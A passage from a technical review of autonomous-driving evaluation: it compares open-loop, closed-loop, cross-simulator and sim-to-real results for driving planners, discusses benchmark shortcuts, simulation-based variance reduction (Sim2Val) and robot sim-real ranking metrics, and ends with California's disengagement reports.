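| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 92 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 77 |

The rank correlation across these six planners is about −0.77. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which often controls simulated traffic, drove better than all four learned planners.

Dauner and colleagues then doubled PDM-Closed's open-loop score, from 42 to 84, without changing how the car drove. They let a neural network adjust the part of each planned path more than two seconds ahead, but the simulated car's controller uses only the first two seconds. An early version of the planner with this network won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, whose organisers averaged open-loop and closed-loop scores.

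### Compounding errors and shortcuts

Open-loop and closed-loop rankings differ partly because errors compound when a planner's own decisions determine where the car goes next. In one nuPlan scene, IDM got a low open-loop score because it chose a different lane from the human driver, but a high closed-loop score because it stayed on the road. PDM-Open followed the human's lane, but half a second into the simulation it was extending its own small errors, and it eventually left the road.

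In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured this build-up at junctions. When they placed a planner called garage at points along the human's drive, its plan left a one-metre corridor around the human's path in 2% to 3% of frames. When garage had driven itself there, its plan left the corridor in 12% of frames.

Codevilla and colleagues found a partial remedy that needs no closed-loop test. They added images from cameras pointing 30 degrees left and right, which resemble what a car sees when it has turned off course. The correlation with completed trips rose from 0.39 to 0.77.

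A planner can also match the human path without sensing the road. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) gave a small network only the car's speed, acceleration, rate of turn and driving command. Its average path error on nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives, was 0.35 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD and 0.46 for UniAD, two well-known planners that also use cameras. This works because 73.9% of nuScenes is straight driving, where a car that keeps moving as it was usually ends up close to the human's position. The network would fail in a merge when the lorry ahead braked.

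VAD seems to have learned much the same shortcut. Its planned paths barely got worse when Li and colleagues replaced its camera images with blank ones, but became absurd when they changed the speed reading to 100 metres per second. The ranking also reversed when the measure was how often a planned path crossed the edge of the road. This happened in 2.93% of cases for the network without cameras, against 1.59% for UniAD.

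### Testing recovery without a full simulation

In the pseudo-simulation of Cao and colleagues, a planner plans first from real images and then from prepared views, about 12 per scene. A view at distance d from the point where the first four-second plan would have taken the car gets the weight

w = exp(−d² / 2σ²), with σ² = 0.1

and dividing each weight by the total makes them add up to 1. Suppose d is in metres, the views stand in a row half a metre apart, and the car would end up 0.1 metres from one of them. That view gets about 60% of the weight, and its neighbours get 28% and 10%. A planner therefore loses little for failing from a place it would never have reached. The final score is the first score times the weighted average of the others, so a planner that scores 0.9 from the real images and 0.5 from the prepared views gets 0.45.

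Across 83 planners, this score had an R² of 0.8 with closed-loop scores in nuPlan, compared with 0.7 for the best earlier open-loop method. Average displacement error had almost no correlation with the closed-loop scores. Most of the improvement over displacement error therefore came from scoring simulated collisions and progress, which the earlier method already did. The prepared views added a smaller gain. They also reduce computation, because the planner has to plan 13 times per scene instead of 80.

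A planner might do worse in the second stage just because the redrawn images look odd. To test this, Cao and colleagues redrew the original views and gave them to a planner that had learned only from real images. Its score fell slightly, from 62.3 to 61.0. It fell to 44.2 on the displaced views, so most of the drop came from being off course.

The R² of 0.8 comes from two closely related tests. Both use nuPlan recordings and IDM traffic, and the 83 planners are variants of only five designs. Cao and colleagues do not claim that their score predicts how real vehicles perform.

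### NAVSIM against Bench2Drive

Wang and colleagues compared two benchmarks that have much less in common. NAVSIM scores a single four-second plan made from real camera images, while in Bench2Drive the planner drives whole routes in CARLA. Wang and colleagues collected published results for 15 planners, eight of which had complete results on both. The NAVSIM score is

N × D × (5T + 2C + 5E) / 12

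where N is avoidance of at-fault collisions, D is staying on the drivable area, T is keeping enough time before a possible collision, C is comfort and E is progress.

| Planner | NAVSIM score | Collision avoidance (N) | Progress (E) | Driving Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
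| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |

The rank correlation between the NAVSIM score and the Driving Score is 0.90. Path error was far more weakly correlated with the Driving Score. In a separate set of seven planners, the rank correlation was −0.36, where −1 would mean that planners closer to the human path always scored higher.

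The components of the NAVSIM score differ widely in how well they predict the ranking by Driving Score. Progress has a rank correlation of 0.83 with the Driving Score, staying on the drivable area 0.71, time to collision 0.59 and collision avoidance only 0.45. The product of the progress and drivable-area components ignores collisions, yet its correlation is 0.90, the same as the full formula's.

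SafeDrive has the best collision avoidance of the eight, yet it falls from third on NAVSIM to fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to its caution, which they think loses it points for slow driving and running out of time, but their own data fit this explanation poorly. SafeDrive makes more progress on NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, which both move ahead of it in the Bench2Drive ranking. The Driving Scores were also calculated under the looser of Bench2Drive's two sets of rules, which has no penalty for slow driving. SafeDrive may still hesitate in ways that a four-second test can't detect, such as waiting too long for a gap, but the published scores don't show that it does.

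The low correlation for collision avoidance is uncertain. All eight planners score between 97.8 and 99.5, so close to the maximum that a few scenes can change their order. Without SafeDrive, the correlation rises from 0.45 to 0.67. With only eight planners, a 95% confidence interval around 0.45 runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.9. Repeated runs of the same planner on Bench2Drive can differ by about five points, more than the gap between VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt.

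Avoiding collisions matters in Bench2Drive, but the results make the Driving Score a doubtful measure of safety, because a planner can do well on it mainly by completing more routes. Codevilla and colleagues had found a similar split in CARLA, where the share of the route completed correlated at only 0.44 with the distance driven between infractions. A buyer who wants the planner that crashes least needs the collision counts. On NAVSIM, the difference between 97.8 and 99.5 may be the most important one in the table, because the points lost to collisions fall from 2.2 to 0.5.

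### Planners of a single design

Wang's eight planners differ in their sensors, training data and type of network, and any of these could affect one benchmark more than the other. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, reduced this variety by testing 82 variants of one planner, TransFuser, on CARLA routes that averaged 1.5 kilometres. Agreement with the Driving Score was still poor. Two refined measures of steering error had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with it, compared with about 0.65 in Codevilla's simpler tests.

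Aich and colleagues did better by giving more weight to errors in scenes where the planner is unsure. They judged how unsure it was by running the same scene through the network several times, randomly switching off some connections each time, and seeing how widely the answers varied. This measure reached 0.69, compared with 0.61 for the best earlier one, and 0.80 when they compared several trained networks instead of switching off connections. They also tuned how much each kind of error counts, so the advantage may shrink with other planners. The NAVSIM-style score did worse in CARLA than it had in nuPlan, perhaps because it is based on the assumption that other road users will be accommodating.

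Waymo's researchers found much closer agreement. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained 84 models of one design, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, on about 447,000 hours of human driving. As they spent more computing on training, the models predicted recorded paths more accurately and also failed less often in closed-loop simulation. The number of failures η fell with training compute C roughly as

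η = aC^b + K

where b is negative and K is the number of failures that would remain however much computing they used.

In the closed-loop test, the models drove through 30-second scenes in which some road users replayed recorded movements and others reacted to the model's driving. The researchers first adjusted the models to be about equally assertive, because a timid model can avoid collisions by not moving. They argue that earlier studies found disagreement because those studies compared planners with different designs and training goals.

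This is good evidence that an engineer who enlarges one model can use open-loop results to track its progress, but it doesn't help much in choosing between two companies' planners. Waymo's definition of failure also makes agreement easier to find. A model fails if it causes a collision, travels much further than the human driver did, or travels much less far. Training teaches the models to imitate human drivers, so the two distance failures amount to imitating them badly. The published curve combines all three kinds of failure, so it doesn't show how quickly collisions alone declined.

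### The same planners in three simulators

Closed-loop simulators don't always agree with each other either. Gao and colleagues ran the same planners in HUGSIM, AlpaSim and Odyssey, three simulators that rebuild realistic camera views from recorded drives. They used 269 turns at junctions from the three simulators and counted how many each planner completed without leaving the road, stalling, missing the turn or causing a collision.

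| Planner | HUGSIM | AlpaSim | Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 68% | 9% | 33% |
| UniAD | 57% | 4% | 9% |
| DrivoR | 54% | 13% | 38% |
| garage | 51% | 54% | 41% |
| AutoVLA | 42% | 19% | 13% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 42% | 66% | 28% |
| Recorded human drive | 88% | 100% | 89% |

HUGSIM and AlpaSim rank the six planners in nearly opposite orders, with a rank correlation of about −0.84. The correlation is 0.06 between HUGSIM and Odyssey, and 0.37 between AlpaSim and Odyssey. Six planners are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, and the HUGSIM results have wide margins of error, but chance is very unlikely to explain WA-JEPA's fall from 68% to 9%.

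NAVSIM results did not predict these failures. The four planners in the table that were tested on NAVSIM's second version scored within about three points of each other, and their plans succeeded in 86% to 95% of the benchmark's turns.

Planners did best on the benchmark that their developers had used. Five planners, including one that Gao and colleagues trained, had such a "home" benchmark. On average, they completed 64% of turns there and 36% on the other two benchmarks. Some were not trained on the home scenes, but their developers may have picked the version that scored best on those scenes.

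Many of these turns failed because of very small heading errors. Gao and colleagues rotated the plans for 71 failed turns to correct the car's heading, typically by less than two degrees, and the car then completed 36 of the turns without incident. When they rotated the plans by the same angle in a random direction, the car completed three. Slight differences in how simulators draw the road or move the car could therefore plausibly change which planner scores highest.

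Even within one simulator, the overall score can hide such failures. WA-JEPA and garage both score 0.46 on HUGSIM, although WA-JEPA completes many more turns. The score depends mostly on how a planner reacts to vehicles that HUGSIM adds to the scene, some of which steer straight at the car. The recorded human drive, which can't react to these vehicles, scores 0.88 without them and 0.15 with them.

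Engineers found the same problem in the commercial simulators that car makers use. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), Borg and colleagues repeated tests of a driver-assistance system in two of them, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, to see how much the results depended on the simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) cites several studies in which the same driving test gave inconsistent results in different simulators.

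### Rankings that change with the traffic

Two simulations with the same roads and recordings can produce different results depending on how the other cars are controlled. *CaRL* (2025) compares two learned planners, CaRL and Diffusion Planner, in nuPlan. CaRL leads by one point, 91 to 90, when the other cars repeat their recorded movements, and by eight points, 91 to 83, when they follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM).

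Neither recorded traffic nor traffic simulated with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) behaves quite as people do, and the choice between them affects even the score of a human drive. In Dauner and colleagues' tests, a replay of the human's own drive scored 94 among recorded vehicles but only 80 among IDM vehicles.

IDM traffic may also favour planners that resemble it. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), by nuPlan's developers, acknowledges that the IDM planner may have an unfair advantage among vehicles that follow nearly the same formula. PDM-Closed, which beat every learned planner in 2023, extends IDM.

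*nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the IDM vehicles with ones trained on recorded traffic. On a set of difficult scenes, PDM-Closed beats Diffusion Planner 75.2 to 68.8 in IDM traffic but loses 67.3 to 75.7 in learned traffic. On a random set, it stays ahead in both, but its lead shrinks from 8.4 points to 2.2.

The learned traffic is probably more realistic, since the replayed human drive's score on the difficult scenes rises from 68.8 to 85.9. But a diffusion model controls that traffic, and the planner whose score rises most is also a diffusion model. It may benefit from this similarity, as PDM-Closed did in IDM traffic. Finding out whether it drives better would require testing both planners in traffic that resembles neither.

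### Planners that have learned the test

A planner trained in a simulator can learn patterns specific to that simulator. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) describes a planner for CARLA that receives the exact positions of nearby objects instead of camera images. It learned to imitate a rule-based driver, and on Bench2Drive, where routes average 150 metres, it scores 92.4 to that driver's 97.0. On CARLA's official validation routes, which average 12.4 kilometres, the planner scores 28.6 and the rule-based driver 61.6. The drop from 92.4 to 28.6 exaggerates the difference, because the validation routes use a modified Driving Score suited to long routes. As a share of the rule-based driver's score, the planner's score falls from 95% to 46%.

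Even the score of 28.6 partly reflects the planner's familiarity with the town where those routes run, because it had trained on drives there. When the researchers removed that town from the training data, the score fell to 13.4. Some of the fall may be due to less varied training data, since the town had supplied almost 40% of it.

The researchers then moved the roadworks into the opposite lane, and the planner still swerved as if they were straight ahead. When the traffic cones were removed but the large warning sign was left in the road, it didn't react. It had learned to swerve for cones, which works in CARLA because its roadworks always look alike. It would fail at real roadworks marked with a sign but no cones.

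Planners can also rely on shortcuts in simulators based on real recordings. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, trained planners on Waymo's public recordings and then removed some of the surrounding cars at random. The planners drove worse, even though an emptier road should be easier, which suggests that they partly used irrelevant cars as cues. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to extract a planner's predictions of nearby vehicles' movements from its internal signals. In near-collisions, the planners identified the dangerous vehicle too late, although their ordinary closed-loop results were good.

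### The same test run twice

A software test is flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails when nothing has changed. In principle a simulator should give the same result every time, but *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists several reasons why many don't, including physics calculations, image rendering and programs that run in parallel. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) summarises a study of CARLA which found that a third of driving scenarios were potentially flaky. The figure depends on the simulator and on what counts as a failure. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports only 1% to 5% in its own experiments.

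If the outcomes on a third of Bench2Drive's 220 routes were coin tosses, two runs of the same planner would typically differ by about two percentage points in success rate, and by more than five about one time in twenty. Developers can reduce this noise by averaging repeated runs, but many published scores come from a single run.

Repeating a test doesn't remove a simulator's consistent errors, so some researchers combine simulators. *Simulator Ensembles* treats a result as more trustworthy when two simulators produce it. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) tested a lane-keeping system in two general-purpose simulators and prioritised the failures that appeared in both. Combining the simulators predicted failures on a digital twin, a simulated copy of a particular physical vehicle, better than using either alone. The twin is still a simulation, though, and two simulators can share an error. For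 example, if both overestimate tyre grip, both could show a car stopping in time when a real one would not.

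## Whether a car behaves on the track and road as it did in simulation

Engineers run the same driving system in a simulator and in a physical car, in matching situations, and compare the results. This can expose errors that simulators share, which comparing simulators with each other can't. If the simulated car passes a test that the real one fails, the developer gains false confidence, and if only the simulated car fails, engineers waste time on a fault that the real car doesn't have.

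*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of how simulated tests differ from real ones. Just over half (132) directly compared matched simulated and real results. Only 61 covered more than one of four subjects: sensor readings, vehicle dynamics, driving behaviour and safety outcomes. Many studies can therefore show that simulated camera images differ from real ones, but not whether the difference changes what the car does.

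### A hesitant pedestrian on a test track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) took one scene from a simulator to a test track. In the scene, a car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian steps into the road, hesitates and then walks on. The researchers built a digital copy of the GoMentum test site in California from laser scans and photographs, and ran Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in it. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted.

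A search program drew values at random and simulated 1,294 versions of the scene. The researchers counted a version as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, which happened in 2% of them. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the centre, so in those versions a pedestrian straight ahead would have been at most 40 centimetres from the bumper.

The researchers chose seven versions to test on the track. A Lincoln running Apollo drove them 23 times in total, with a dummy pedestrian on a motorised platform.

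| Result in simulation | Versions | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but similar to unsafe versions | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Of the runs that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and one ended in a collision. Of the runs that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track. This makes simulation a good way to choose track tests, which take a lot of labor. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scene and another half day for about 25 runs. If they had picked 23 of the 1,294 versions of the scene at random, they would most likely have missed all the ones that were unsafe in simulation.

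The 93.3% is less reassuring than it looks, because about 49 versions were safe in simulation for every unsafe one. If the track results held for all 1,294 versions, about 16 of the 26 that were unsafe in simulation would be unsafe on the track, and so would about 85 of the 1,268 that were safe in simulation. Most of the dangerous versions would therefore have passed in simulation. This calculation probably exaggerates the problem, since the researchers deliberately took most of their safe runs from versions close to the unsafe ones. But five clean runs of the clearly safe versions are too few to confirm that. At 95% confidence, they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%.

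Results on the track also varied widely from run to run. In one version, the simulated car kept 4.8 metres from the pedestrian, while the real car's closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs. In another, the simulated car kept 5.9 metres away. The real car kept about 6 metres away in two runs but came within 1.9 metres in a third.

Fremont and colleagues list possible causes of the mismatches. The platform couldn't start the dummy automatically at the right moment, so someone started it by hand when a countdown ended. GPS errors could have shifted the car's starting position. The simulator's physics was incomplete, and its laser scans may have been sparser than real ones. Apollo also ran on different computers in simulation and on the track, which could have changed its timing.

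The researchers measured the pedestrian's actual timing in four track runs, then simulated each run five more times with that timing to see how much of the gap remained. On a measure that treats a metre and a second as equal, the worst deviation averaged between 5 and 11 between real and simulated drives, but only between 1 and 4 among repeated simulations. In some runs the simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator handled the uphill slope badly. The researchers concluded that their simulator was not yet accurate enough to guarantee anything about the real car.

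### Agreement on speed and distance

Volvo's engineers found a closer match between simulation and track, using a narrower test. In *Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving*, Fei, Andersson and Tingberg (2024) ran the same driving software on a test track and in software-in-the-loop simulation, where the real software drives a simulated vehicle. In one scene, the car approached a stationary vehicle at 70 kilometres an hour. In another, a slower vehicle cut in. In the hardest, the vehicle ahead changed lanes on a bend, revealing a stationary vehicle.

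For each run, the engineers compared the simulated and real curves of speed, distance to the other vehicle and acceleration over time. Most of the correlations were above 0.9. Curves can correlate highly even when their values differ, so the engineers also calculated relative errors, which ranged from 2% to 9% for speed, 5% to 44% for distance and 15% to 37% for acceleration. The 44% error came from one run of the hardest scene.

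In simulation, the software received the exact positions of nearby vehicles instead of raw sensor data. The engineers had also matched the starting speeds, the other vehicle's movements and, in some scenes, the range of the simulated sensors to the track runs. Their results are therefore evidence about planning, control and vehicle physics, but not about whether the car would have detected the other vehicle in time.

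Other researchers have trained driving software in simulation and then put it in a real vehicle. Nine of the 235 studies in the review were about this kind of transfer. A successful drive shows that the software learned something useful, but one system isn't enough to tell whether higher simulator scores go with better driving on the road.

### Whether the sensors or the physics cause the mismatch

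Researchers can find out which part of a simulator causes the disagreement by replacing its parts with real ones, one at a time. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco did this in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), using a small car on indoor tracks. Aich and colleagues also used small cars, which are cheap to crash, in their work on offline metrics.

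The researchers tested two driving systems. One was a neural network that steers directly from camera images and was trained only on real ones. The other detects obstacles with a depth sensor and plans a path around them. Each system was tested in four stages: full simulation, a real car receiving simulated sensor data, a real car whose real sensor data had virtual obstacles added (mixed reality), and a real car with nothing simulated. A run failed if the car left the road or hit an obstacle.

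| Failed runs | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Everything real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera system, easy layout | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera system, hard layout | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Depth-sensor system, hard layout | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

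In the hard layout, full simulation predicted failures that the camera system did not have in reality and missed failures that the depth-sensor system did have. Using a real chassis made little difference to the camera system's results when the images were still simulated. Tests with real images and virtual obstacles produced the same number of failures as fully real tests in every row of the table.

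The researchers then gave the depth-sensor system the exact positions of the obstacles. It passed all eight runs in simulation and all eight in reality, so its earlier failures had come from detecting the obstacles badly. The simulated car's left turns were 45% too tight, and it travelled 30% too far for the same throttle. Neither of these errors in the simulator's physics caused a failure in these runs, but the car moved at less than a metre per second. Such errors may matter much more when a lorry brakes on a wet motorway.

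Simulators that rebuild scenes from camera recordings should narrow the gap between simulated and real camera images. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that three camera-based driving systems made nearly the same path errors on nuScenes scenes rebuilt with 3D Gaussian Splatting as on the original images. But this was an open-loop test, so every view came from the path of the recording car, where the reconstruction has the most data. A gap appeared when one of the systems, UniAD, drove in closed loop. Some of it may come from UniAD's compounding errors and some from flaws in the images rendered from new positions. Separating the two causes would require a real car that strayed from the path in the same way.

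### Using simulation to save road tests

An inaccurate simulator can still be useful if its errors are consistent. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by NVIDIA researchers, used control variates, a statistical technique in which a measurement that is easy to collect reduces the uncertainty of one that is harder to collect and tends to rise and fall with it.

Suppose a developer wants to know how close its cars come to other vehicles at junctions, on average. In a sample of road tests, the average is 10 metres. Simulating the same events gives an average of 12 metres, and simulating many more junctions gives 11. The simulations suggest that distances in the road sample were one metre greater than usual, so the developer lowers the road estimate from 10 metres to about 9. The simulator adds two metres to every distance, but this doesn't affect the estimate because the correction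 uses only the difference between the two simulated averages.

Let F be the real measurement and G the simulated one. The developer has n events with both measurements and k additional events with only the simulated one. The estimate is

average of F + β × (average of G in the additional events − average of G in the paired events)

where β sets how much of the simulated difference to apply. In the example above, β was 1. A larger β removes more of the luck in the road sample but also adds noise from the simulated averages. For any β, the variance of the estimate is

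(1/n) × (Var(F) − 2β Cov(F, G) + β² Var(G)) + (1/k) × β² Var(G)

This is smallest when β = k/(k + n) × Cov(F, G)/Var(G). With that value, the variance becomes

Var(F)/n × (1 − k/(k + n) × ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between F and G. The first factor, Var(F)/n, is the variance of a plain average of the road measurements. The second shows how much of it remains. If ρ is zero, simulation doesn't help at all, and if k is very large, the fraction that remains approaches 1 − ρ².

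### The junction data

Luo and colleagues had 138 junction events from road tests of a driving system, each paired with a simulation of the same event, and 781 additional simulated events. The simulator rebuilds scenes from recorded drives. For the distance to the nearest vehicle, the correlation between road and simulation was 0.995. The formula gives

1 − 781/919 × 0.995² = 0.159

so the variance should fall by about 84%. The variance that the researchers estimated directly from the data fell from 1.037 to 0.178, or by 82.9%. A plain average would need 138/(1 − 0.829), or about 807, road events to be equally precise. The estimated distance moved from 10.6 metres to 9.6, and its standard error shrank from about 1.0 metre to 0.4.

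The method also reduced the variance for lane centring, the car's average distance from the middle of its lane, by 81.7% at junctions. On bends, with 75 paired events and 423 additional ones, it reduced the variance by 69.5% for the distance to other vehicles and by 74.3% for lane centring. These large reductions are useful to a developer who wants to know how a car behaves on average.

They don't show that simulation can replace road miles in an estimate of crash rates. Neither measure counts crashes, and even with a very high correlation there can be errors that matter in an emergency. The variance of the plain average implies that the distance to the nearest vehicle had a standard deviation of about 12 metres across the 138 events. With that spread, a correlation of 0.995 still leaves a typical error of about 1.2 metres. An error of that size hardly matters when the nearest vehicle is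 20 metres away, but at one metre it could turn a near miss into a crash.

Each simulation also began with two seconds of the recorded drive, and the driving system then had control for only eight seconds. The simulated car therefore started with the same speed, position and surrounding vehicles as the real car. Part of the correlation probably comes from differences between the scenes, not from accurate simulation of the driving. At an empty junction, for example, the nearest vehicle will be far away in both simulation and reality, almost regardless of how the car drives.

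The method would have much less data for crashes. In 138 events without a crash, F would be zero every time, so there would be no correlation to calculate. Even with enough data, the benefit might be small. If a simulator reproduced half of the real crashes, and half of its simulated crashes had no real counterpart, the correlation would be about 0.5. Unlimited simulation would then reduce the variance by only 25%, so a developer who needed 100 million road miles would still need 75 million.

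Another experiment in the same paper suggests that dangerous moments are harder to estimate than average behaviour. In nuPlan, the researchers used low-compute open-loop tests to improve estimates of closed-loop results. At junctions, the correlation was only about 0.43 for whether the time to a possible collision fell below one second.

Luo and colleagues present the method as a way to estimate averages and say that developers also need to measure rare outcomes and test known kinds of failure. The theory assumes that the road and simulated events are both a fair sample of the driving the car will do, but companies often collect the most interesting or dangerous events.

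A high correlation in one task doesn't guarantee a high one in another. The researchers also tested a four-legged walking robot, measuring how much its speed differed from the commanded speed over two seconds. Across 200 paired trials, the correlation between simulation and reality was only 0.07, and adding 400 more simulations reduced the variance of the estimate by about 0.3%. They then used 50 of the pairs to train a small neural network to correct the simulated results, which raised the correlation to 0.62. The variance still fell by only about 6%, partly because those 50 pairs couldn't also be used for the estimate.

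### How badly a simulator can mis-rank systems

Sim2Val estimates the performance of one driving system. A developer choosing between several systems needs a correct ranking, or at least one whose mistakes have minor consequences. Robotics researchers have more evidence on ranking, because a robot arm can fail hundreds of times without hurting anyone.

Researchers often use a measure called mean maximum rank violation. When the simulator puts two systems in the wrong order, the size of the violation is the difference between their real success rates. Each system is given the largest violation that involves it, or zero if there is none, and the measure is the average of these values over all systems.

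Suppose three driving systems pass 90%, 88% and 60% of their road tests. One simulator reverses the order of the first two, and another reverses the order of the last two. The rank correlation is 0.5 for both. Each system's violation is the gap in road-test pass rate between it and the system it was swapped with. The first simulator's violations are 0.02, 0.02 and 0, with a mean of 0.013, and the second's are 0, 0.28 and 0.28, with a mean of 0.187, which is 14 times as large. A developer who relied on the second simulator could choose the system that passes 60% of its road tests over the one that passes 88%.

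The measure can make a serious ranking error look small when failures are rare. If two driving systems have 1 and 10 crashes per million miles and the simulator ranks them in the wrong order, the violation is only 0.000009 crashes per mile, even though one system crashes ten times as often as the other.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators for vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Five of these models performed up to nine tabletop tasks in each simulator and on a real robot arm. During the tests, the researchers changed the lighting and image quality, the layout, the wording of the instructions or the objects.

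| Simulator | Rank correlation with reality | Pearson correlation | Mean maximum rank violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.128 |

These averages combine very different results. VLA-Arena ranked the five models in the same order as the real tests when the researchers reworded the instructions, but its rank correlation with those tests was zero when they changed the lighting and image quality. Unfamiliar objects reduced the models' success most on the real arm, whereas a changed layout reduced it far more in VLA-Arena. With only five models and about 45 real trials behind each success rate, some of the ranking errors may be due to chance.

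The result also depends on how developers use the simulator. After the models were trained on a few examples from REALM, the rank correlation between their simulated and real results rose from 0.70 to 0.88. Ten examples per task worked best. With twenty, the simulator was worse at predicting which changes would cause trouble than with no training, probably because the models had adapted too closely to it.

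*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) achieved a closer match by building a simulated copy of each real scene from a video. Across seven tasks and five kinds of model, the average Pearson correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91, and the mean maximum rank violation was 0.018. When the team tested the same models without additional training in PolaRiS, an earlier simulator that also copies real scenes, the correlation was more than 0.59 lower.

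Their training experiments show that training a model in simulation can widen the gap between its simulated and real success rates. Before training on simulated data, one model succeeded in 30% of simulated trials and 28% of real ones across 13 tasks. After training, it succeeded in 61% and 46%. The real robot had clearly improved, but the gap had grown from 2 points to 15. On seven tasks that were not in the training data, real success stayed at 26%.

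Comparable evidence for cars is scarce. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports a test of six versions of Xiaomi's driving software in a world model, a neural network that generates what the car will see next in response to its actions. For both hazardous lane changes and late braking, the six versions ranked in the same order as in tests of real vehicles. The Pearson correlations were −0.88 and −0.84, presumably negative because the simulator's score rises as the fault becomes rarer. This is encouraging for engineers choosing between versions of the same software. With only six versions, though, a 95% confidence interval for the stronger correlation runs from about −0.24 to −0.99, and the test doesn't show how the simulator would rank software from different companies.

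### Which behaviour carries over

Simulated cars match real ones best in ordinary driving. When a simulation starts with the right speed, position and surroundings, the simulated car can stay close to the real one for several seconds. Volvo's and NVIDIA's tests support this, as does Waabi's own realism score. But in Volvo's tests, acceleration matched less well than speed, which matters in an emergency because the outcome depends on how hard the car brakes.

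Close decisions carry over less reliably from simulation to the track. Fremont and colleagues studied Apollo's records of their six unsafe track runs and found that in four, the planner kept switching between giving way to the pedestrian and going first. A small difference in timing can change such a decision, so a simulator may reproduce the scene almost exactly and still get the outcome wrong. Timing differences could also explain why one version of the scene led to a near miss in one run and a gap of about six metres in two others. In another of the six unsafe runs, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk round the car.

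In the run that ended in a collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. Tests in a simulator that gives the planner perfect information can easily miss such failures, and the small-car tests show that tests with simulated sensors can miss them too. Mixed reality helps because most of the car's sensor input is real. But the added obstacle is still computer-generated, and each test covers only the light and weather at the time.

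These studies report only one physical crash involving a full-size car, the collision with the dummy, so they can't show whether simulated crashes match real ones in number or severity. Developers need records from public roads to determine that.

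## Whether disengagements measure safety

Most developers can't wait for enough serious crashes on public roads to check a simulator's predictions. Test drivers take over from the software far more often than cars crash, and for years California published how often each company's drivers took over. If takeovers rose and fell with the danger, a developer could use them to check a simulator within months.

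### How the counts became a league table

From 2014, California required companies testing autonomous vehicles on its public roads to report disengagements. Under the old rule in the California Code of Regulations, each annual report covered the year to 30 November. For every disengagement, the company gave the type of road, the cause in plain language and who or what had switched off automated driving.

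Outsiders had little to compare companies by except the test miles each reported per disengagement. Claims Journal (2020) called the disengagement reports a selective snapshot, but also the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public. In *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, the campaign group Consumer Watchdog used the 2025 figures to argue that Nuro, which supplies driving technology for a planned Uber robotaxi, was not ready to carry passengers.

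| Company | Test miles, 2025 | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

The California DMV, which collected the disengagement reports, warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) that they are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

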